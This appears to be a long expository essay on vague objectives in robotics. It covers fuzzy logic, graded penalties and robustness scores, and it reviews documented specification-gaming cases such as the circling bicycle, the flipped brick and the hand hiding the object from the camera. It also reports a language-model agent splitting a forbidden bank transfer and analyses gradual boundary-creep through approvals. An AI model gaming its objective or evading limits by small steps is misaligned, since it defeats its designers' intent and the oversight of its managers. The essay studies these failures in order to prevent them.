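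Elkan begins with the controller's rules for "and" and "not", and with a matching rule by which "or" takes the higher grade. He adds that logically equivalent sentences must have the same grade. Now let "the obstacle is close" have grade 0.3 and "the floor is wet" have grade 0.4, and consider two sentences that are equivalent in ordinary logic:

- It is not true that the obstacle is close and the floor is not wet.
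- The floor is wet, or else the obstacle is not close and the floor is not wet.

The first has grade 1 − min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.7. The second has grade max(0.4, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6. Elkan proves that if sentences of these two forms must always have equal grades, then any two claims must have either the same grade or grades that add up to 1. If any claim is wholly true, every grade must then be 0 or 1, and fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic.

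Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that nobody in the field seriously accepts the added requirement. If a man of 1.75 metres is "tall" to grade 0.5, then "tall or not tall" also has grade 0.5, so some equivalences of ordinary logic cannot hold. Klir and Yuan called it "absurd" to impose an outside requirement on a system and then blame the system for the result. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) later described the theorem as almost obvious. These replies seem to defend fuzzy logic successfully as its users define it, but Elkan's answer is still a useful warning to engineers. Someone tidying up a set of rules could easily swap one of those sentences for the other, and with the figures above, this would unintentionally lower the grade from 0.7 to 0.6.

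De Silva and Attikiouzel raised another objection. An aeroplane has crashed, and nobody knows whether John Doe survived. If someone gives "John Doe is alive" grade 0.5, then "he is dead" also has grade 0.5, and so does "he is both alive and dead". The objection is right about using grades to express ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains, mainstream fuzzy logic calculates the grade of an "and" sentence from the grades of its parts, and probabilities do not work that way. Dubois, Prade and Smets also distinguish the two, since whether Doe is alive, unlike whether someone is tall, has a definite answer that nobody knows.

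Elkan's larger claim was that fuzzy controllers owe little of their success to fuzzy logic. Controllers in use typically had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule depended on another rule's conclusion, and engineers or learning programs had tuned the numbers by watching how the machine behaved. Elkan argued that other numerical rules would have done as well under those conditions. Berenji, who built controllers at NASA, replied that the controllers had so few rules because the words in them were fuzzy. A single word such as "close" covers a wide range of distances, and interpolation fills in the cases between rules. Elkan granted that interpolation was an important advantage, but pointed out that the number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

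Chandrasekaran supported Elkan with an experiment on Mycin, a medical expert system from the 1970s that attached numbers to uncertain conclusions. When researchers made those numbers much coarser, Mycin solved its cases just as well, because its medical knowledge pointed strongly to the right answers. This is indirect evidence, since Mycin was not a fuzzy controller, but it suggests that an engineer who is unsure whether "close" should be 0.7 or 0.65 at some distance may not need to worry, as long as only a controller uses the number.

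### Following rules and maximising a grade

The precise grade matters more once a program searches for actions that score well on it. Kaminka found that the robot's sonar sometimes reported an object 10 centimetres away as 2 metres away. This is dangerous in a controller because the robot may fail to turn, but the controller only reacts to readings and doesn't search for situations that produce false ones. Suppose instead that a reinforcement learning program earns points for short trips and for a high grade of "away", measured by the same sonar. If a particular angle of approach makes the sonar report nearby objects as distant, the program can earn both kinds of points by using that angle, and further training will make it do so more often.

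The line between fuzzy controllers and fuzzy goals is not sharp. Flakey's controller also preferred the actions with the best combined grades, but it searched only among commands for the next moment, using grades that people had written for that purpose. It could not plan a long route that exploited a mistake in those grades. The search can also happen before the robot moves. Several researchers in Saffiotti's survey used learning methods to write or tune their rules. If a learning method tunes the rules to raise a flawed score, the finished controller can exploit the flaw without searching itself.

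Kaminka could change how the robot moved by adjusting the weights on its two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and reaching the goal. More weight on avoiding obstacles made it hesitate to enter narrow places, while more weight on reaching the goal made it keep going. An optimiser's objective needs a similar choice about how much clearance is worth, even when the engineer never writes down a weight.

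### Fuzzy goals and constraints

Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, proposed a general way to choose an action when the goals or constraints have no sharp boundary, even when the machine is exact. One of their examples of a fuzzy constraint is that a cost should not be "substantially higher" than a stated amount.

On their account, goals and constraints work the same way, since each gives every option a grade. The decision is their intersection, the fuzzy set of options that satisfy all the goals and constraints together, and the agent takes the option with the highest grade in that set. For the robot at the pit, "take a short route" and "keep away from the pit" become two membership functions. The engineer still has to specify how to grade a route on being both short and away from the pit.

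Bellman and Zadeh's main answer is the minimum, as in the controller's rules. This is a "hard and", because a high grade on one requirement can't make up for a low grade on another. They also discuss a "soft and", which multiplies the grades and so allows trade-offs. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | "Away" | "Short" | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
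| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

With the minimum, the robot takes route A. With the product it takes route B, giving up some clearance for a much shorter trip.

This makes the minimum look safer, but it ignores every grade except the lowest. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the yard, so that no route scores above 0.2 for "short". A route that passes 3 metres from the pit's centre has grade 1 for "away", and one that passes at 1.4 metres has 0.2. Under the minimum, both score 0.2 overall, so a planner that breaks ties by path length will choose the route at 1.4 metres. Under the product, the routes score 0.20 and 0.04, so the robot stays at 3 metres.

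Using the product instead of the minimum doesn't always reduce clearance. Take the earlier trip from 10 metres west of the pit's centre to 10 metres east, and let "short" fall evenly from 1 for a path of 20 metres to 0 for a path of 22. The minimum is highest when the robot passes 2.41 metres from the centre, where both grades are 0.71. The product is highest at 2.92 metres, where "away" has grade 0.96 and "short" has 0.57. The product increases when a small change raises one grade by a larger percentage than it lowers the other, and in this yard adding clearance at 2.41 metres does that.

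Neither calculation has an explicit weight, but the ramp for "short" has much the same effect. If an engineer changes only the definition of "short", so that it reaches 0 at 21 metres instead of 22, the robot's route under the minimum calculation passes 2.11 metres from the pit, 30 centimetres closer than before.

### The pit with a graded penalty

The engineer can instead leave path length in metres and add a penalty for a low grade. If *r* is the closest the robot comes to the centre and L(*r*) is the length of the shortest path at that distance, the planner minimises

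L(*r*) + *w* × (1 − grade of "away" at *r*).

The weight *w* is a price in metres. It sets how much extra travel the planner will accept to raise the grade from 0 to 1. For the ramp from 1 to 3 metres, the results are:

| *w* | Closest distance to the centre | Grade | Path length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 m | 0 | 20.00 m | 20.60 |
| 1 | 2.47 m | 0.74 | 20.62 m | 20.88 |
| 2 | 3.00 m | 1 | 20.91 m | 20.91 |

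With *w* = 0.6, the robot drives straight through the pit. The best detour passes 1.49 metres from the pit and totals 20.68, slightly more than the 20.60 for the straight path with the full penalty. The detour is worse because the first metre of clearance lengthens the path but leaves the grade at 0.

A minimum or a product would never allow this, since a route with grade 0 for "away" would score 0 overall. The sum allows it because a grade of 0 lowers the total by only a finite amount. The engineer can fix this by adding a threshold test for the pit itself. If the rules forbid the robot from coming within 1 metre of the centre, then with the same weight it passes at 1.49 metres.

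With *w* = 1, the robot stops partway up the ramp. Each extra metre of clearance raises the grade by 0.5, which reduces the penalty by the equivalent of half a metre of travel. The extra travel needed per metre of clearance grows as the robot moves out, and it reaches half a metre at a distance of 2.47 metres. Beyond that point, the added travel outweighs the reduction in penalty.

With *w* = 2, each extra metre of clearance lowers the penalty by the equivalent of one metre of travel. Even at 3 metres from the centre, the detour adds only 0.61 metres of travel per metre of clearance, so the robot would move further out if the grade kept rising. But the ramp ends there, so the robot has no reason to go further. Any weight above about 1.22 gives the same path, so raising *w* from 2 to 200 would change nothing. The engineer's choice of 3 metres therefore matters in the same way as the cut-off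 in a threshold test.

Rounding off the ramp removes this edge. The engineer can replace the old grade *s* with 3*s*² − 2*s*³, which rises steeply in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1. With *w* = 2, the robot passes at 2.79 metres. It always passes closer than 3 metres, because the last few centimetres add almost nothing to the grade.

Grading also doesn't guarantee that small changes in the objective lead to small changes in behaviour. As the engineer raises the weight *w*, the robot keeps driving through the centre until *w* reaches about 0.80, when the best path jumps to one that passes almost 2 metres away. The score changes smoothly with distance, but the planner must pick one path, and two very different paths can be almost equally good under the objective.

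The same weight can also produce different clearances on different trips. With *w* = 1, a robot that starts and finishes 20 metres from the centre passes at the full 3 metres, because a detour adds less to a long trip. If it starts and finishes 5 metres from the centre, it drives straight through. A 2-metre threshold would keep the robot 2 metres away on all of these trips. An engineer who uses a graded penalty therefore has to test it on the whole range of trips the robot will make, or keep a threshold as well.

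### Robustness scores

Many current planning programs use a different kind of graded score. Engineers write the task in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The program then calculates a robustness score, which is positive if a plan satisfies the task and negative if it doesn't, and whose size shows by how much. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, apply this to spatial relations between objects that they represent as polygons. Their scores for two of the relations are:

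- "far from" = distance − cut-off
- "close to" = cut-off − distance

"And" takes the lowest score among the conditions it joins, "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest score over time. Suppose a vehicle must always stay at least 3 metres from the pit and eventually come within 1 metre of the fence. If it never comes closer than 3.4 metres to the pit and ends 0.2 metres from the fence, its scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so the plan scores 0.4.

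The score for "far from" has no upper limit, unlike a membership grade, and zero is an ordinary cut-off. The optimiser's solution therefore depends on how the engineer uses the score. If a plan only has to score above zero and the planner minimises travel, the vehicle will pass just outside 3 metres, as it would with a threshold test.

If the planner maximises the score instead, the vehicle moves away from that edge but may still do something nobody intended. "Close to the fence" scores highest at zero distance, so the best plan stays at least 4 metres from the pit and ends with the vehicle pressed against the fence. Driving through the fence scores equally well, because overlapping objects are also at distance zero. If the engineer adds a requirement that the vehicle must not overlap the fence when it arrives, that requirement gets its own score, which rises with distance from the fence.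 Because the plan's score is the minimum of the individual scores, the best place to stop is now about half a metre from the fence. Nobody specified that distance, but it is a much more sensible reading of "close to" than touching the fence.

Taking the minimum also means comparing scores that may have different units. Luo and colleagues measure clearance as a distance, but their score for whether two objects face the same way has no unit. Switching from metres to centimetres would make every clearance score 100 times larger, and a different requirement might then have the lowest score.

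What Luo and colleagues add to earlier work is a way to calculate gradients, which tell a program how to move each object to raise the score. The same gradients can adjust the cut-offs to fit human demonstrations, so the distance for "far from" can come from how people actually moved objects. To get useful gradients, they replace the exact maximum with a smooth approximation:

smooth maximum = τ × log(sum of e^(score ÷ τ)),

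where τ (tau) is a small positive number that controls the smoothing. As τ shrinks, the result approaches the true maximum. They obtain a smooth minimum from the same formula by reversing the signs.

The approximation can count a failure as a success. Suppose an engineer smooths "eventually" in this way with τ = 0.1, and the vehicle waits 1.3 metres from the fence for 50 time steps. It never comes within 1 metre, so its exact score is −0.3. But the approximation adds up the 50 near misses, giving a smooth score of −0.3 + 0.1 × log 50, or about +0.09, which counts as success. For "always", the error makes the test stricter, so 50 steps that each score 0.4 get a smooth score of only about 0.01. An engineer can limit both errors with a smaller τ, and can catch a false success by checking the finished plan against the exact formulas before the vehicle moves.

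## Recorded cases of agents gaming spatial objectives

Researchers have recorded trained programs behaving like the vehicle in the worked example, which waited 1.3 metres from the fence and still passed. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. By April 2020 they had collected about 60 examples. The best-known spatial ones date from 1998 to 2019 and come from simulations, so they are better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often current robots fail.

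### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. The program had to learn to balance before it could go anywhere. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* (Randløv, 1998) describes this stage for Danish readers. At each time step, the program read how far the bicycle was leaning, how far the handlebars had turned, and how fast both were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average, the program fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

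In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then gave the bicycle a destination. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), it was 1,000 metres from the start. A program rewarded only on arrival could ride for a very long time before reaching such a distant goal by luck, so researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping.

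Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on their first attempts to train a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. The program received rewards for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and the bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The bicycle circled its starting point, although some later accounts say it circled the goal. The difference matters for deciding what went wrong, because a bicycle circling 20 metres from the goal might count as near it, but this one never came within 900 metres.

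To see why circling earned reward, suppose the program gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle of radius 30 metres around the start, its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres, so every lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. The circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap and can keep earning more.

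Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The program started at the top left, and the goal was at the bottom right. Every move right or down earned 1 point, and points were worth 1% less with each move that passed. Alternating between right and left forever is therefore worth about 50 points, while a direct trip to the goal is worth a little over 30. Even with a 20-point prize at the goal, the direct trip would be worth less than the loop. Over 100 attempts, the program got worse at reaching the goal as it learned to collect points in a loop.

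### How potential-based shaping removes the profit

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The engineer gives every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference, and the extra reward is the change in potential.

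With this rule and γ = 1, the bicycle gains 60 points on the half of the lap that brings it closer and loses 60 on the other half. The same happens on any closed route. If the bicycle rides from A to B to C and back to A, every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

In a version from Klassen's slides, every move loses 1 point and arriving earns 100. If each forward move also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and then back gains 1 point overall, so the bicycle does best by repeating the two moves forever. Under the potential rule, the backward move also takes away the 3-point bonus, so the two moves together lose 2 points, as they would with no bonus.

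Under this rule, the extra reward can't change which route is best, even when γ is below 1 and a bicycle can earn points by standing still. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ is 0.99, a bicycle standing still 1,000 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points at every step. The discounted value of 10 points a step forever is 1,000 points. A bicycle that rides to the goal from the same place also gets shaping rewards worth 1,000 points, and so does a bicycle that takes any other route.

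Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves a program's best behaviour unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best behaviour, unless the engineer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged. In the grid experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues turned the same advice about moving right and down into potential-based rewards, and their program learned much faster than one without advice.

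### What the method requires and what it can't repair

The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes attempts that end because time runs out. Suppose the potential is 1,000 minus the distance to the goal, γ is 1, and the engineer sets the potential to zero on arrival but forgets to do so when time runs out. A bicycle that arrives loses all the shaping points it has earned, while one that waits 50 metres from the goal until time runs out keeps 950 of them. Waiting therefore scores higher if arrival is worth less than 950 points.

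The guarantee covers the ranking of all behaviours, not only the best one, but it doesn't cover how quickly a program learns. In the example with γ = 0.99, a bicycle 1,000 metres from the goal can move up to about 10 metres further away in one step and still earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that any smoothly varying potential will sometimes give a reward with the wrong sign like this, which can mislead a program early in training.

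More fundamentally, shaping preserves whatever the original objective favours. Müller and Kudenko note that the original reward has to provide the reason to finish at the goal, because potential-based shaping can't create it. If an engineer rewards distance from the centre of a trench when the danger is at its edge, adding a potential may help the vehicle learn the wrong route sooner.

Shaping is still common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and identified 13, with high confidence, as using it. Several penalised a car for leaving the centre of its lane, which would also discourage it from moving over to give a cyclist more room.

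*CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller by rewarding it at every time step for matching a commanded speed and heading. A bicycle riding in circles would match the heading on only part of each lap. The controller also earns a constant reward for staying upright, which it could collect while standing still. To prevent this, the designers gave speed and heading more weight than staying upright.

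### The flipped Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their simplest reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else. This gave an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, so they also designed shaping rewards for parts of the task.

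Krakovna and colleagues describe one such reward, which was meant to get a robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. When the arm was not touching the red brick, it earned points for the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the brick upside down on the table instead of stacking it.

A different height requirement would not have helped. If both bricks are 2 centimetres tall, stacking one properly puts its underside 2 centimetres above the table. Flipping it onto its studs puts the underside at least as high, so the flipped brick meets any minimum height that the stacked brick meets.

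Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face be aligned with the top face of the blue brick. "Aligned" needs a tolerance, so the repaired objective has borderline cases, whereas the faulty version failed even though it had none.

A reader commenting on *Specification gaming* at first took "bottom" to mean whichever face was lowest at the time. Under that definition, flipping the brick would earn nothing, since one face always rests on the table. One question to the designer would resolve this ambiguity. The reader also asked why the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on the blue one, which would have scored higher, and wondered whether flipping it on the table was easier. If so, more training might have led the arm to stack the brick upside down.

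Potential-based shaping could have fixed this case if the arm also earned a simple reward for finishing the stack. Flipping the brick would then have brought no lasting gain, and stacking would have been the best plan. If height was the whole objective, the method would have left flipping as rewarding as before.

### The hand in front of the camera

Paul Christiano and his colleagues tried a way of training programs in 2017 that does not need a written formula for the task. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, and a second program learns a score that predicts these choices. In the version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe, the prediction is

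chance of preferring clip A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If clip A scores 2 points higher than clip B, people should choose clip A about 88% of the time. The first program then trains to get a high score.

Krakovna and colleagues report that a simulated hand, trained using a person's judgments of video clips, was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the person thought the hand was holding it.

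The evaluator wanted the fingers to close around the object but saw the scene from only one angle. The hand and the object overlapped in the image, so the distance between them appeared to be zero, and even an evaluator who insisted on a smaller gap would have approved. A view from the side would have shown the gap. Krakovna and colleagues say that further human feedback can correct a learned reward, but that works only if people can see what is wrong.

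### The moved table and the missing rules

In FetchPush, a simulated task, a robot arm pushes a block to a target on a table. The attempt succeeds if the block ends up within 5 centimetres of the target, according to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator. A bug report on an earlier version describes an arm that learned to move the table instead of the block.

The test compared the positions of the block and the target in the room, so the arm could pass by moving the table with the block on it. Requiring the block to be within 1 centimetre of the target would only have meant that the arm had to move the table more precisely. An engineer could prevent this by fixing the table to the floor or measuring the block's position relative to the table. But someone who cared only about where the block ended up in the room might have been satisfied with the original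 result.

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019), simulated teams played hide-and-seek. The hiders earned points while all of them were out of the seekers' sight. In rare cases, hiders learned to take a box and run away endlessly. This kept them hidden, and the original reward did not limit where they could go, so the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for leaving the play area.

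A hobbyist's log, *Problem and Setup*, describes a similar case with a real robot, which steered by camera at a fixed speed and lost points for hitting obstacles. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do forever in a large enough space. Like the hiders, the robot had satisfied its objective, which penalized collisions but didn't require it to go anywhere. Its builder then added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

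### Rewards for getting close

Objectives that reward an agent for coming within a set distance look like the most promising place to find agents exploiting a vague boundary. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained programs to find their way through street photographs. A program had reached its goal once it was within 100 metres. To help it learn, the designers also gave it part of the reward at distances *d* between 200 and 100 metres:

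early reward = (200 − *d*) ÷ 100 × goal reward.

With this formula alone, a program could wait 110 metres from the goal and collect nine tenths of its reward at every step. The designers anticipated this and gave the early reward only once at each photograph, and only if the program was getting closer.

The designers admit that a longer path could still earn slightly more. Suppose the photographs are 10 metres apart. On a street leading straight to the goal, the early rewards add up to 4.5 times the goal reward. On a slanting street, where each photograph is only 8 metres closer to the goal than the last, they add up to about 6.2 times. The designers therefore counted only rewards at the goal in their reported results. They do not report a program circling to collect points.

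Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent there. Their example has three abstract states, which we can imagine as stages in a delivery. A robot earns 1,000 points for handing over a parcel and then needs about 100 steps to fetch the next one. To speed up learning, the engineer adds 50 points for each step the robot spends at the customer's gate. The robot averages about 10 points a step if it keeps delivering, but it earns 50 points a step if it stays at the gate and never delivers anything.

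Moving the gate's boundary would not solve this either, because the robot would wait wherever the bonus applied. Potential-based shaping would solve it by rewarding the robot for approaching the gate but not for staying there.

People can also create such a bonus by accident. Marklund and colleagues show that if a person prefers one clip to another because of what they expect to happen next, a program that learns from those choices may attach the reward to the earlier step. For example, someone who likes seeing a robot arrive at the gate because a delivery usually follows could teach it to wait there.

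### Whether vagueness was to blame

| Case | What the designer wanted | What the objective measured | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | reach the goal | metres gained, ignoring metres lost | wrong quantity |
| Lego brick | red brick on top of blue | height of the red brick's underside | wrong quantity |
| Hand | fingers around the object | how the scene looked from one camera | wrong quantity |
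| Table | block pushed across the table | block's position in the room | wrong quantity |
| Hide-and-seek | stay hidden inside the play area | being out of sight | missing condition |
| Hobbyist's robot | drive around without hitting anything | collisions | missing condition |

No threshold would have prevented any of these cases. They are not always easy to classify. The FetchPush objective could also be said to lack a rule against moving the table, but even then the 5-centimetre limit did not cause the problem.

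Vague wording may have contributed indirectly to the error with the hand. It is hard to say exactly when a hand has grasped something, which may be one reason to ask people to judge clips. But vagueness doesn't explain the error with the table, where the target was an exact point. A more precise instruction would not have been enough for the Lego task either. "The red brick's underside is attached to the blue brick's studs" has very few borderline cases, but an engineer in a hurry could still have measured height instead of attachment.

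*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical program that loses points in proportion to the square of its distance from a goal. The program goes around a maze instead of through it. Changing the distance that counts as "near" would not help here either.

### The evidence for exploited cut-offs

In a clear case of an agent exploiting a vague boundary, the objective would measure the right thing, and the agent's results would cluster just inside the cut-off. People would doubt that the original word applied to those results. If the engineer moved the cut-off, the results would move with it.

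None of the recorded cases meets this description. The city-navigation designers predicted that programs might linger near the goal, but prevented it. The learners with cost budgets, discussed earlier, are better evidence that programs use most of what a limit allows. But their limit explicitly allowed some time in a hazard, and nobody asked people whether the resulting behaviour still counted as avoiding the hazards. The 2026 benchmark for "next to" has a suitable 2-inch limit, but its control programs were trained to imitate people, not trained on the score.

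So there are no well-documented cases here. That is only weak evidence that such behaviour is rare, because people who collect examples are usually looking for something else. Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, is meant for "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A flipped brick obviously qualifies, but a vehicle that passes a pit at 2.1 metres under a 2-metre rule probably doesn't, even if its manager is unhappy. Krakovna and colleagues say that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, and that they have no objective way to separate the good from the bad.

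The usual way of reporting results can also hide the behaviour. An arm that leaves every block 4.9 centimetres from its target has a 100% success rate under the 5-centimetre rule, the same as an arm that places every block exactly.

Researchers could test for this directly in FetchPush by fixing the table in place, adding a small penalty for each arm movement, and training the arm separately with limits of 3, 5 and 8 centimetres. They would record where each block stopped and ask people whether it was "at" the target. If the earlier analysis is right, the blocks would stop just inside each limit, with some extra room if the arm's pushes were inaccurate. Without the movement penalty, the arm would have less incentive to stop there.

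## Crossing a vague boundary by small steps

An agent can exploit a vague word even when nobody has chosen a cut-off for it, if a person approves its moves one at a time. Suppose the robot makes the earlier 20-metre crossing, from one side of the pit to the other, once a day. At first it passes 5 metres from the centre, and each morning it proposes a route one centimetre closer. The manager wants it to keep away from the pit, but approves each change because one centimetre never seems to affect whether it does. After 400 mornings the robot passes 1 metre from the centre, which is plainly too close, and its trip has shrunk from 22.56 metres to 20.10.

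This is the sorites argument carried out in actions. Someone who reads the argument can reject its absurd conclusion and look for the mistake, but each of the manager's approvals moves the robot, and the next request starts from its new position. If the robot loses points for travel, and small requests succeed where large ones fail, it can learn to make small ones without intending to trick anyone.

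If the manager asked every morning whether the route still kept away from the pit, they would probably say no at some point, like the manager in the earlier example who watched a vehicle creep towards the pit. But if they instead compare each day's route with the previous day's, they will find no difference that matters on any of the 400 mornings.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a related case with an exact limit. A language-model agent in a simulated bank split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones, although its instructions also prohibited splitting.

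### Quinn's self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who does this to himself. He agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try all the settings, but he must then return to his current one and either stay there or move up by one. Every move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move back down.

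He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to be choosing between $10,000 and nothing. If he always takes the money, he reaches the last setting after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. He then has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give all the money back to return to 0.

The man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Such preferences are intransitive. With transitive preferences, anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. The man's preferences form a loop, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. The manager similarly accepts each shorter route over the previous one but would rather have the first route than the last.

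Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that the same step can be perfectly reasonable by itself. They describe Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 by researchers for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Barry may surely accept, even if his pain is already as bad as the self-torturer's would be at the setting where he ought to stop. Similarly, a manager could let the robot pass one centimetre closer on a single day to get round a parked lorry. A good solution has to explain why a series of such steps is different.

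### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave someone with the same goods and less money. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100. He trades C for B, B for A, and A for C, and ends up with C and $97.

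The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, but he can't cycle through it because he can't turn the dial back. If he could, he would pay $10 million to return from 1,000 to 0 and then, with the same preferences, accept the first $10,000 again. Similarly, a manager who noticed the robot at 1 metre could send it back to the 5-metre route and start approving one-centimetre changes again the next morning.

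Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. On that theory, the self-torturer's preferences are irrational and he should change them. Portmore says in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that this avoids Quinn's question of how the man should act given the preferences he has. An engineer has a similar problem because they can't improve the manager's preferences, but they can choose which of the manager's judgments the objective uses.

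Portmore also considers the view that people should take account of what they will actually do later. On this view, a manager who expects to approve every later request should refuse the first one. This keeps the robot safe, but only by forbidding a harmless route 4.99 metres from the centre. Portmore rejects both this view and the rival view that only what a person could do later matters.

### Whether every step is harmless

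Arntzenius and McCarthy dispute Quinn's argument in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). According to Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of their reply, the self-torturer could try the settings in various orders and describe each one many times. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. His descriptions of the first and last settings differ greatly, so the percentages must change somewhere in between. He should treat such a change as evidence of slightly more pain, and eventually another $10,000 will not be worth the extra pain.

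Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and that a difference in percentages does not show that he feels any worse. They add that the puzzle doesn't depend on imperceptible steps, because most people would also accept a large sum for a slight but noticeable increase in pain.

The reply works better for the pit, because the manager is worried about the robot falling in, whether or not anyone can see a centimetre's difference. Suppose the manager would refuse a single move from 5 metres to 1, because the added danger outweighs the 2.46 metres of travel saved. If the danger added and travel saved by the small steps sum to those of the large one, then for at least one small step the added danger must outweigh the travel saved.

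A graded score includes these small losses. On the earlier ramp for "away", each centimetre closer lowers the grade by 0.005, so the robot gains nothing by splitting a large move into small ones. But if a reviewer ignores any loss below 0.01, the robot can go from grade 1 to grade 0 in one-centimetre steps without an objection. The engineer therefore has to add up the unrounded losses.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the standard theory by treating the puzzle as a sorites. In a made-up version with precise values, the value of the money rises steadily, while the pain grows slowly at first and then quickly. The self-torturer is best off at setting 10 and should stop there. Real preferences are vaguer, so the best setting lies somewhere in a borderline zone. The claim "If this setting isn't the best, the next one isn't either"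 seems right at every step but is false at one of them. Elson advises stopping anywhere in the zone, because stopping outside it certainly misses the best setting.

For the robot, this would mean stopping where it is unclear whether a shorter trip is still worth the extra danger. Those places may not be the borderline cases of "away". If the pit is very deep, the routes with the best trade-off might all be clearly away from it.

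Elson also distinguishes all-or-nothing goals from goals that can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A shepherd who wants a pile of stones to mark a trail might keep putting off the work, because one stone never makes the difference. If he waits until he can't finish by nightfall, he may as well give up, since a partial pile is useless. The self-torturer, by contrast, should still stop after going too far, because each further step makes things worse. An engineer who scores "away" as 1 or 0 gives the robot an all-or-nothing goal like the shepherd's, so once the robot has lost the point, it has no reason to avoid going closer still.

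Elson admits that truly imperceptible steps remain a problem. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, it is hard to justify refusing $10,000 to avoid a difference that nobody can feel. Budolfson (2024) raises another difficulty in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Suppose someone starts at the best setting and may move up only once. The move would make them worse off overall, but the added pain seems insignificant and the $10,000 does not. Even someone who accepts that a best setting exists might therefore find it reasonable to move past it.

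### Fixing a stopping point in advance

Quinn himself argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015) quotes him in *The Problem of Self-Torture* as saying that a strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts. The man may revise his plan if he learns something new, but another offer of $10,000 is not new information.

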